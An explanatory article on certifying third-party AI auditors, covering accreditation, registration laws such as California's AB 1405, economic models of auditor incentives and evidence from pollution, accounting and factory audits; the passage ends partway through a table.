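# Certifying third-party AI auditors: a profession and its standards across countries

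## What an AI audit is and who checks the auditor

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. Auditing is one part of AI assurance, the wider set of practices for measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. Assurance also includes red teaming, in which testers attack a system to make it produce harmful outputs, and impact assessments, which estimate before launch how a system will affect people.

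A market for these services already exists. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimated that the British market had more than 524 companies and about £1 billion of gross value added in 2024, and called the quality of their services "currently unclear". Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, count only about 80 British companies that specialise in AI assurance. Laws and customers increasingly call for an outside auditor, but few rules set out who is fit to be one.

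The word "audit" has no settled meaning. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and experts, and several with a background in financial services wanted to reserve the word for checks with fixed standards and known consequences. Others used it as a convenient label when talking to clients. The stricter usage has considerable merit, since nobody can certify that auditors are good at their job without some agreement about what the job is.

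*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, gives a strict definition of an audit. The auditor starts from criteria, which may come from a published standard, the audited organisation's policies or the law. She then gathers objective evidence, which consists of records, measurements and statements of fact that others could verify. She compares the evidence with the criteria to produce findings of conformity or nonconformity, and draws a conclusion from the findings as a whole. Testing a chatbot for a week and reporting whatever seemed worrying may be useful, but it is not an audit in this sense.

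### What an audit can examine

Larkfield, an invented company, sells software that screens job applicants by reading their CVs and giving each applicant a score. An auditor could ask several different questions about the software, and each needs its own evidence.

She might ask how Larkfield governs its AI, including who approves a new version, who reads the complaints and what happens after an error. The policies, roles and controls involved make up an AI management system, and the standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for such systems. The evidence comes mostly from documents and staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that train the most capable models, lists board minutes, organisation charts, approval emails, internal incident reports and signed statements from management. It also lists staff interviews and walkthroughs,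 in which the auditor follows a piece of work from start to finish.

The auditor needs access to the model itself to learn how it behaves, because minutes won't show her. The most limited form is black-box access, where she sends inputs and sees outputs. For example, she could give Larkfield's software pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. White-box access covers everything, including the training data and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and gray-box access falls between the two. For general-purpose models, Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to have versions with minimal safeguards, because when a model refuses a dangerous request, the auditor learns little about whether it could have fulfilled it.

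The question may also be a legal one. New York City's Local Law 144, which deals with automated hiring tools, defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor (intro.nyc). The wording of such a law affects what counts as evidence. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), defines "historical data" as data from an employer's or employment agency's own use of a tool. An auditor may therefore need figures held by Larkfield's customers rather than by Larkfield. The California Legislature's *AB 1405* (2026), a law on AI auditors, instead covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law, so the auditor would again rely on documents and interviews.

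A good result on one of these questions is weak evidence of a good result on the others. Larkfield could keep excellent minutes and still sell software that marks women down. Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of judging a whole organisation by one part of it an "abstraction error". The answers also go out of date at different rates. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance in depth once or twice a year, whereas a software update can make a conclusion about a model's behaviour misleading within days or weeks.

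Whatever the question, the auditee (the organisation under audit) holds most of the evidence. It may be reluctant to share training data for commercial reasons, or may never have kept usable records. The UK government lists both among the obstacles assurance firms face.

### First, second and third parties

When Larkfield's own staff check the software, they are doing a first-party audit. When a bank that buys the software sends people to check it, ISO calls the audit second-party because a customer has an interest in the supplier. Under ISO's definition, independent auditing organisations, government agencies and regulators carry out third-party audits.

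Groves and colleagues define the terms differently. Their glossary classes an auditor who has a contract with the auditee as a second party, and only a reviewer without such a contract as a third party. An auditor appointed by a government could be a third party. An outside firm that Larkfield hires and pays is therefore a third party by ISO's definition but a second party by theirs. Their stricter usage is reasonable because an auditee that contracts with an auditor has some influence over it. They concede that the distinction can blur in practice, and most audit laws let the auditee pay the auditor. AB 1405 does not treat reasonable compensation for the audit as a forbidden interest in itself, but it bars other financial, business or employment ties that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence.

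From here on, "third-party auditor" means an auditor outside the audited organisation who has no stake in the result, even if that organisation pays the fee. A company's internal audit department does not count, however much freedom its managers give it.

### The chain of checking

Suppose Larkfield is British, and a customer wants proof that it governs its AI properly. Larkfield hires a certification body, which audits others against a standard and issues certificates. The body's auditors read Larkfield's records and interview its staff. If they find that its AI management system meets the standard, the body certifies the system. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a person, process, product or organisation meets a standard.

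The customer may never have heard of the firm that issued its certificate. Accreditation is meant to address this problem. Under the legal definition in the UK government's *Conformity assessment and accreditation policy in the UK*, accreditation conveys "formal recognition that a conformity assessment body is competent" to carry out a specific activity. (Conformity assessment means testing, inspection, auditing and certification against stated requirements.) In Britain, only the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) can give this recognition. The Department for Business and Trade's guidance page for businesses, *Accreditation*, repeats a common description of the work as "checking the checkers".

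The government recognises UKAS as the sole national accreditation body under regulations of 2009, and the law requires ministers to monitor it at regular intervals. UKAS must also undergo regular peer evaluation, which a diagram in its *Why accredited providers are the right choice* (2022) shows as a link in the chain alongside UKAS's own accreditation work. This part of the oversight is circular, because accreditation bodies examine one another.

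Larkfield pays the certification body, which pays UKAS, and UKAS generally funds its accreditation work from those fees. Both the certification body and UKAS therefore depend on money from the organisations they check. This is less of a problem for UKAS because it is Britain's only accreditor and a not-for-profit, so British certification bodies cannot turn to a more lenient one. Larkfield, though, can choose among certification bodies.

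A company can also choose a certifier that nobody has accredited. The UK's Department for Business and Trade acknowledges that certification bodies are concerned about the growing number of organisations offering certificates without UKAS accreditation. It warns that falsely claiming to be accredited may be an offence, but this does not apply to certifiers who make no such claim. Accreditation of AI certifiers is also new. In September 2025 UKAS was still piloting accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for that work. Individuals could also get certificates of their skill in AI assurance, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them.

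Registration means entry on an official list of auditors, and it may or may not involve a test of skill. In the UK government's roadmap, it means that a professional authority assesses a person's skills, knowledge and experience before adding them to the list. California's new registry requires no exam. From January 2029, nobody may offer or conduct an audit covered by AB 1405 without registering. To register, an auditor must supply contact details, a description of its services, any certifications it holds and a written account of its procedures. The state must publish a prominent notice that registration is not an endorsement.

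### People, processes and firms

Larkfield's customer might reasonably ask whether somebody has vouched for the individual auditor, the method or the firm. The UK government considered all three as ways to improve quality and chose to start with individual auditors.

An individual auditor keeps her certificate when she changes jobs, and employers can look for it when hiring. But teams usually carry out AI audits, and a certificate covers only one member's knowledge and skills. The practitioners whom Groves and colleagues interviewed named technical fluency, law and policy, and risk management as the core areas of knowledge, and doubted that any one person would have depth in all of them. AB 1405 likewise requires the people on an audit to have the necessary knowledge and skills *collectively*.

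Certifying the process means giving a quality mark to a procedure, such as a bias test or a risk assessment, whoever carries it out. BSI, the British standards body, already runs a testing service for algorithms and datasets based on ISO/IEC 24027, a technical standard for measuring bias. Two customers who bought a test with such a mark could expect roughly the same thing. The drawbacks are delay and rigidity. Under the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval took six months to a year on average, according to a 2021 survey, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. The UK government also worries that a mark on an AI audit method could lead people to believe experts agree on the method when they don't.

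Accrediting the firm covers problems that the other routes miss. A well-trained auditor with a sound method will still do poor work if her employer allows two days for a two-week job, and an assessor who looks at how the firm runs its audits might notice. But accreditors work from standards, and those for AI auditing were few and narrow when the roadmap appeared. Accreditation also doesn't establish how good the individual auditors sent to Larkfield are. A serious scheme would probably need to combine all the routes, which is expensive for a young industry that includes small companies.

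### What a profession adds to an exam

Established professions require much more than an exam, which shows only what a candidate knew on one day. Drawing on the sociologist Harold Wilensky, Groves and colleagues say an occupation becomes a profession as it acquires a full-time workforce, associations, specialised training, codes of conduct and legal safeguards such as licensing.

An auditor can cite a code of ethics when a client presses her to soften a finding. Continuing training keeps her knowledge from going out of date, which is a bigger danger with AI than with most subjects. Medicine and law have long required regular reassessment of their members. In its stronger form, registration lets the public see who may practise, and an authority can revoke it.

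Inspection and discipline come after the work is done, and the best-known example is in American accounting. After the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board sets standards for auditing public companies' accounts, and it registers, inspects and disciplines audit firms. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, with the power to revoke credentials. Its inspectors could review the records of a finished audit to check whether the evidence supported the conclusion, which no entrance exam can do. Such reviews depend on auditors keeping their records, and AB 1405 requires registered auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years.

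Liability is another check on auditors, because it makes them answerable for carelessness. Brundage and colleagues would hold auditors accountable for breaches of confidentiality through contracts and professional sanctions. They also ask for safe harbours, which are legal protections for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. Too much liability may leave nobody willing to sign an audit, but an auditor's signature gives little assurance if the auditor has too little liability for it.

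### Competence, independence and acceptance abroad

A certification system is worth building only if people can use it to answer two questions about Larkfield's auditor, the first of which is whether she is competent. ISO's guidelines define competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results, so a credential has to predict good audits, not just good exam marks. The guidelines also aim for auditors who work separately to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances. Researchers could test that directly by giving two auditors the same system, although auditors who agree can both be wrong.

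The other question is whether the auditor will report what she finds. Paying her the same fee whatever the result helps, but Brundage and colleagues regard it as insufficient, because an auditor may still suspect that next year's contract, or continued access to the company, depends on a favourable report. Competence does not solve this problem, since a skilled auditor who wants to keep a client can find a respectable reason for saying nothing more easily than an unskilled one can.

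Larkfield's British certificate may not be recognised when the company sells its software in New York and Paris. Countries sometimes sign mutual recognition agreements to accept audits or certificates issued under each other's systems. Where Britain has such an agreement, the Department for Business and Trade considers recognising certificates from foreign bodies whose accreditor has its own agreement with UKAS. This works only if both sides have an accreditor and their certificates cover the same thing. Larkfield's British certificate covers how the company manages its AI, while a bias audit in New York examines how its software treats applicants.

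## Theoretical arguments for and against certifying auditors

Customers need certified auditors mainly because they can't easily tell a good audit from a bad one, even long after delivery. If Larkfield's CV-screening software passes an audit and no complaint follows, the auditor may have done careful work or hardly any. The software may even be unfair without anyone noticing, since rejected applicants don't see how it scored their competitors.

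A later scandal doesn't prove that the auditor was careless either. Larkfield may have updated the software after the audit, or a customer may have used it for jobs the audit never covered. To find out, someone would have to go through the auditor's working papers or repeat her tests, which customers can seldom do. Economists call a service like this a credence good, meaning that the buyer takes its quality on trust even after paying.

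### How weak audits could drive out good ones

The economist George Akerlof described how hidden quality affects a market in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), a paper about used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of the best cars find that price too low and keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale falls, buyers lower their offers, and more good cars leave the market.

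Some invented figures show how this could happen to audits. Suppose a thorough audit of Larkfield's software costs the auditor $90,000 and a cursory one costs $20,000. A report that customers knew to be thorough would bring Larkfield $120,000 in extra business, and one they knew to be cursory would bring $30,000. If half of audits are thorough and nobody can tell which, a report is worth $75,000 on average, so Larkfield won't pay more than that. Thorough auditors lose money at that price, and could cover their costs only if at least two-thirds of audits were thorough. As they leave, the average falls until only cursory audits remain, even though Larkfield and a thorough auditor would both have gained from a deal at $100,000.

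The problem is worse for audits than for cars, for two reasons. First, an auditor decides how many hours to put in, whereas a car's owner can't easily change its quality. Even in a market full of diligent auditors, each one could save $70,000 by doing less thorough work and still charge the price that buyers pay because the others are diligent. Second, Larkfield may prefer an auditor who finds nothing, whereas a car buyer wants a good car.

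Certification could stop the decline by making quality visible. With these figures, a thorough audit is worth $30,000 more than it costs and a cursory one $10,000 more, so a scheme that restored thorough audits would be worth having if it added less than $20,000 to the cost of each. An entrance exam alone wouldn't restore them, because an auditor who passed could still do cursory work and clear $100,000 on an audit that sold for $120,000, while an honest colleague cleared $30,000. The certifier therefore has to review finished audits as well. Drawing on financial auditing, Farley and Lansang (2025) favour a combination of this sort, in which professional auditors carry out mandatory audits under established standards and government oversight.

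### When the auditee chooses and pays

Larkfield picks its auditor, pays her and has a large say in what she sees. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a study of what AI policy could learn from audits in other fields, argues that such an audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a company's check on itself if little action is required afterwards. It cites two companies that sell hiring software. Pymetrics helped frame the questions its auditors asked. HireVue controlled the scope of its audit and required people to sign a nondisclosure agreement before reading the results.

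A simple model shows when an auditor would gain by giving in to a client. Suppose she has found that Larkfield's software marks women down, and she expects to lose the client if she reports it. Let g be the future fees that a false pass would protect, q the chance that somebody exposes the false pass, and L the auditor's loss on exposure, including fines, damages and other clients. A false pass pays if

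g > q × L

In an invented example, an auditor gains $400,000 (g) by falsely passing the software, has a 5% chance (q) of being exposed, and loses $2 million (L) if she is. Her expected loss is $100,000, so the false pass leaves her $300,000 better off on average. If inspectors start re-examining finished audits and raise q to 25%, her expected loss rises to $500,000, and the false pass leaves her $100,000 worse off on average. She breaks even when q equals g divided by L, or 20%.

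How much inspection this takes depends on the inspectors' skill. If they catch every false pass they look at, they must re-examine about 21% of audits to raise q from 5% to 25%. If they catch only half, they must re-examine about 42%, which would be expensive.

A regulator could instead raise L or lower g. On paper, raising L to $10 million deters the auditor as much as raising q to 25%, but a small firm can't lose more than it owns. Lowering g means having the regulator choose the auditor instead of Larkfield, since an assigned auditor has little repeat business to protect.

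The model treats auditors as caring only about money, which is unfair to many of them. It also assumes that the auditor knows about the fault, when weak auditing probably often comes from not looking hard enough. g may include much more than fees. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, rules out payment or any other reward that depends on the findings, ownership by the companies that build the most capable models, and other significant business with those companies.

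Such rules have trouble covering benefits that an evaluator hopes for but nobody has put in writing. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes this criticism of the Forum's separate independence guidelines, arguing that they overlook pending job offers and can't deal with the promise of future access. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator receives a lucrative job offer in the middle of an evaluation. He worries that he would lose the job and any further invitations if he wrote a critical report, so he writes a favourable one without the company having to ask.

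### Whether reputation is enough

One reply is that the market already punishes bad auditors, because an auditor caught giving a false pass would lose her reputation and her clients. In the model, that loss is part of L. When q is 5%, L has to exceed $8 million to deter a false pass worth $400,000. If each client is worth $400,000 in future fees, a firm with five clients has $2 million to lose and a firm with 30 has $12 million. Reputation might therefore deter the larger firm but would do little to deter the smaller one. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many of today's assessors as relatively small and vulnerable to financial dependence on the AI companies they evaluate.

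An audit firm's size does not guarantee good audits either. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, was one of the world's largest accounting firms. Raji and colleagues report the common view that its audit and consulting fees, together with its fear of losing a lucrative client, contributed to Enron's reckless accounting. A partner may depend on one big client for most of her income, while the whole firm bears the loss if a bad audit is exposed. The credit-rating agencies were also well known before the 2008 financial crisis. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) blame the agencies' failure partly on the lack of government oversight and on rules that shielded them from liability for mistaken ratings.

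Two scandals are enough to refute the claim that reputation always prevents false passes, but they can't show how often it fails, since nobody hears about the false passes that auditors refused to give. The effect of reputation also depends on who chooses the auditor. A reputation for strictness brings in business if customers and the public choose, but one for leniency may bring in more if auditees do.

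### The case against certification

Certification still lets customers hire uncertified auditors, whereas licensing makes it illegal to practise without permission. Licensing therefore keeps out more bad auditors, along with some good ones. Raji and colleagues prefer approval by a professional organisation, partly because substantial evidence from other occupations links licensing to a smaller supply of services. The evidence on whether licensing improves quality, including studies of accountants, is mixed.

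AI auditors are scarce. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* cites Brundage's remark that the PCAOB, the American accounting overseer, has about 800 staff, probably more than the whole AI assurance field. He must have been defining the field narrowly, since the UK government counts hundreds of AI assurance companies in Britain alone. Even so, a strict licence could leave small developers unable to find or afford an auditor.

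Strict entry rules could also exclude the outsiders who have found some of the best-known faults. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested facial recognition systems for years without measuring how their errors differed between demographic groups. According to Raji and colleagues, it began measuring these differences after Gender Shades, an outside audit by two researchers. Raji and colleagues want journalists, law firms and public interest groups to be able to qualify as auditors.

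Established firms have reasons to favour demanding rules that they already meet. In *Schellman CEO*, an article about a White House agreement on AI, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. It's a fair question, but Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance services and could gain if they were required. If firms like hers write the entry criteria, they may ask for years of experience or costly procedures that have little to do with good audits.

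Certifiers, like auditors, have a financial incentive to pass those who pay them. If several certifiers compete for auditors' fees, an auditor who fears failing one certifier's assessment can go to another, and a certifier that fails too many applicants loses income. The false-pass model applies again, with the certifier in the auditor's place and g as the fees from the auditors it approves. Giving one body a monopoly, as Britain does with accreditation, removes this competition, but it also removes the pressure to keep costs down and means that a mistaken standard affects everybody.

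The objection that seems most specific to AI is that auditing methods may not be ready. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. An exam written now would test candidates on methods that may turn out to be wrong, and people who had worked to learn those methods would have a reason to resist replacing them.

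Precise rules make auditing easy to certify but not necessarily useful. Under a Chinese standard that Hadfield and Clark describe, a generative AI model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. Two auditors using the same questions would probably agree on the result, but Hadfield and Clark say the effect on the systems' quality is unknown. Vague rules are no safer, since loose terminology, as Bogen (2025) argues in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, lets companies meet formal requirements while ignoring real risks. A sensible compromise might be to certify basic skills and conduct first, and to set expiry dates for any methods the scheme prescribes.

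### Proposed designs

Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes, mostly American, in fields from organic food to nursing homes. Wherever the auditee chose and paid a third-party auditor, the scheme also required some form of accreditation. Their proposals for AI would change every quantity in the false-pass model. Having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or a central fund pay her, would lower g. A national system for reporting AI incidents and a register of audit results would make exposure more likely. An oversight board could raise L by disciplining auditors, and could also vet them for access to confidential systems.

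The drawbacks of this design are easy to underestimate. Raji and colleagues say that government agencies lack the capacity to inspect AI on a large scale, yet somebody would have to match auditors to companies and judge the auditors' work. Rotating auditors weakens their ties to a client, but a new auditor may need a long time to understand a large platform's data. Raji and colleagues also concede that their evidence is selective and that the parts of the design may work only in combination. For instance, access may help only if the auditor is independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to handle both accreditation and funding, which would make the matching simpler but give that body a lot of power.

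Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic, would give private firms a larger role. In the regulatory markets they propose, the government would set the outcome it wants, such as hiring software that doesn't unjustifiably disadvantage protected groups. It would then license several private regulators that can show their methods achieve that outcome. Larkfield would have to hire one of them, but could choose which and switch later. The private regulators would compete on cost and convenience, but the government could suspend or revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve the required outcome. California's SB 813 is similar in that the state would designate the expert auditors.

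The design could also let one audit count in several countries. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators of facial recognition. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the system's outputs, and one uses jury-like panels to judge test cases. Canada licenses all seven, Japan rejects the panels, and the United Arab Emirates rejects the audits of training data. A company that hires one of the statistical testers can sell in all three countries, although each country may set its own targets. The governments don't have to agree on a common standard, but they need enough expertise to judge foreign methods.

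Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might help their clients cheat, and that two or three AI developers may be too few to support a competitive market. They also warn against underfunding the overseer. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, government inspectors had repeatedly reported weaknesses in how the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, oversaw aircraft safety.

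Outcome targets are also hard to use for rare disasters. A government can compare the regulators of self-driving cars by counting road accidents, but it can't wait for biological attacks to compare the firms that test AI models for that danger. Hadfield and Clark propose that an expert group judge whether the testing warrants "high confidence". This is reasonable, but the group would be judging methods again, which outcome targets were supposed to make less necessary.

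*AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), by Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, raises an objection that applies to every design. A weak or ill-defined audit can be used to make a system look accountable, which is called audit washing. Raji and colleagues describe a case that fits. The facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a civil liberties organisation's test method, but accuracy was irrelevant to the legal actions over how it had obtained its pictures. A certified auditor could make such a claim more persuasive. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (2025), Manheim, Martin and colleagues consider external audits better than internal ones, but only under credible standards, and they doubt that industry can write these for itself.

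The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), part of a project that names eight conditions for effective assessment, warns that a badly built system could overlook the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's hiring law, which it says seems too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Certifying auditors wouldn't fix this, because even an excellent audit doesn't protect applicants if it addresses the wrong question.

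### What evidence could settle

If letting auditees choose and pay their auditors distorts audits, those auditors should pass more faulty systems than auditors assigned by a regulator, and the gap should widen as repeat business becomes more valuable. A randomised experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, tested a version of this prediction. If the false-pass model is right, false passes should also fall when inspections begin, even if auditors receive no extra training. If they fell only with training, that would suggest incompetence had been the bigger problem.

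Akerlof's argument assumes that customers can't easily judge an auditor's quality, so it would be weaker if they already paid more for auditors who later proved more accurate. Supporters of licensing need to show that it improves the accuracy of audits enough to justify higher fees and fewer auditors. If certifiers compete by being lenient, those that approve the most applicants should gain business from stricter rivals.

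Researchers could directly test the worry about immature methods by planting faults in an AI system and giving it to pairs of certified and uncertified auditors. If the certified auditors miss as many faults and disagree with each other as often as the uncertified ones, the certificate is weak evidence of competence.

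## Experiments and statistical studies of auditors in other fields

No published randomised trial appears to have tested whether certification makes AI auditors more accurate. Most research on AI audits is at an earlier stage. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed research on audits of integrated AI systems and found that more than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. Fewer than 5% of the studies cited an established standard or certification, and over half of the documents gave the auditor no explicit role.

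The best evidence comes from studies of people who audit other things, such as factory emissions, clothing suppliers and company accounts. Researchers have thousands of these finished audits to examine, and in one case they could repeat the auditor's measurements to check whether the auditor had told the truth.

### A trial with pollution auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler smoke. The report goes to the factory and to the state's pollution regulator.

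On paper, these auditors were well qualified and closely controlled. Each team had four members, with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator recertified the team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the certificate. The requirements for California's new registry of AI auditors are much looser.

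Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found signs that the audit system wasn't working before their experiment began. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost an estimated 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

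With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and left 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

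Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old rules, whose auditors had no warning. The auditors had reported roughly 85% of those readings as within the legal limit, but the colleges found only 56% within it.

The false reports clustered just below the limit. For airborne dust, auditors placed 73% of the plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. Repeat measurements showed 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

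Under the new rules the gap shrank by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to around 5. Some false reporting continued, with auditors placing 39% of plants in the band just below the dust limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and the same firm tended to report higher pollution at plants under the new rules, so the change in reporting wasn't simply a result of better auditors joining the new scheme. The experiment included no extra training, so lack of skill can't have been the main cause of the false reports. The false-pass model predicts this result, since the new rules made a false pass less profitable and more likely to be discovered.

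About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average.) This estimate depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and it falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping them because those plants had long records of violations.

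Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Honest audits probably changed the dirtiest plants most because those plants were the most likely to be punished severely. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit.

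By a tentative estimate, the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300. The cost figure leaves out part of what plants spent on cutting pollution, and the benefit figure depends on uncertain estimates of the harm from pollution.

### Which part of the reform worked

The trial measured the combined effect of random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and accuracy pay, but not how much each contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all four. Separating their effects would have required plants that got some of the changes and not others. Testing all 16 combinations would have left about 30 plants in each group, too few to measure much.

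Studying more plants might not have settled the matter either, because each change might have much more effect in combination with the others than alone. An auditor who earned more but faced no checks could keep the extra money or share it with the factory. With repeat measurements but no random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win clients. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover laboratory tests would have to skip them.

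Accuracy pay began only in the second year, when the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. The timing suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own, but this evidence is weak because anything else that changed for those plants at the start of that year could also explain the jump.

Duflo and colleagues also report tentative evidence on the effect of repeat measurements. After the colleges had checked one of a firm's clients under the old rules, the firm's reports on plants under those rules became more accurate, presumably because it realised that checks could happen there too. This fits with an earlier study they cite, Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), which found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires only when an audit was reasonably likely. The trial provides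 no comparable evidence on random assignment or central payment, the changes that Raji and colleagues recommend for AI.

Two years is a short time to judge such a reform, and the people who repeat the measurements might eventually start colluding with the auditors. About 30% of plants also filed no audit in a typical year, and the worst polluters may have been among them, though statistical corrections for this did not change the main results on reporting much.

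### Bias that auditors don't notice

An auditor in Gujarat who recorded a reading he had never taken knew he had made it up. Many questions in an AI audit call for judgement instead, such as whether a difference in scores matters or whether a safeguard is adequate. An auditor's judgement on these questions could come to favour the client without the auditor intending to deceive anyone.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, looked for this drift in three experiments. The first used 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five invented cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer, for instance on whether a company should record revenue now or later. The researchers told half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that an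 outside investor had.

The auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 4% of the time if the client had no influence. When the auditors gave their own figures for the disputed items, those working for the company gave more favourable ones. That result is harder to interpret because the published test statistic and probability don't match, and only one of them would make the difference significant, by a narrow margin.

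Eight percentage points is a small effect, but the conditions of the experiment left little room for bias. The clients were imaginary, and participants didn't have to defend their answers to them. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", which probably put participants on guard. All the participants had recently left Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, after its collapse, and several worried about their reputations. Years of experience made no difference to the results.

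The other two experiments used members of the public, recruited through newspapers and university noticeboards. In the second, 112 people worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and their two advisers. They read about an invented company, and the buyer and seller bargained over its price with their advisers' help. A panel of professors had valued the company at $14 million. Each adviser also gave the experimenter a private valuation, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the panel's figure.

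Advisers had a reason to be accurate in private, but the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. They also misjudged their own bias. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations averaged $4.2 million below the professors' valuation.

Some advisers received a flat fee, some a share of the outcome, and some only a small base payment and the hope of more business from the client. These arrangements made no clear difference to the private valuations. In the third experiment, everyone received a flat fee, and Moore and colleagues varied how well the advisers knew their clients. The sellers' advisers still gave higher private valuations than the buyers' advisers ($16.5 million against $11.3 million). Advisers who never met their clients seemed less biased, but the difference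 could have been due to chance.

If auditors err this way, flat fees and heavier fines may not be enough. The false-pass model doesn't cover an auditor who believes her lenient verdict, because she sees no risk to weigh.

Still, the results don't show that money is unimportant. The second experiment spread 56 advisers over six combinations of role and pay, about nine in each, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The advisers had also spent the session helping one side get a better price, which an auditor isn't supposed to do, and only the first experiment tested professionals.

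Other laboratory evidence is more encouraging. *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* disputes the 1997 argument by Bazerman and two colleagues that existing arrangements make it "psychologically impossible" for auditors to stay objective. People playing auditors were biased, but the bias disappeared when they belonged to groups that put social pressure on members to conform to the group's goals. This is a reason to build a profession and not just an exam, since colleagues who expect honesty may protect an auditor from her own bias. The same pressure could presumably make her bias worse if her colleagues mainly wanted to keep the client.

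### What goes with a stricter audit

In 2012 a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Only weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) cite the case in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* as a reason to ask what affects the faults such auditors report.

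The researchers obtained records from one of the world's largest factory-auditing companies, covering 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors had checked for child labour, unpaid wages, blocked fire exits and similar violations of the codes that big brands impose on their suppliers. Every factory had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare audits of the same factory by different teams. They also allowed for the year, the number of auditors and factories' tendency to improve from one audit to the next.

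An average audit reported 6.5 violations. Short and colleagues estimated how that number varied with the features of an audit:

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or an agent paid, not the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
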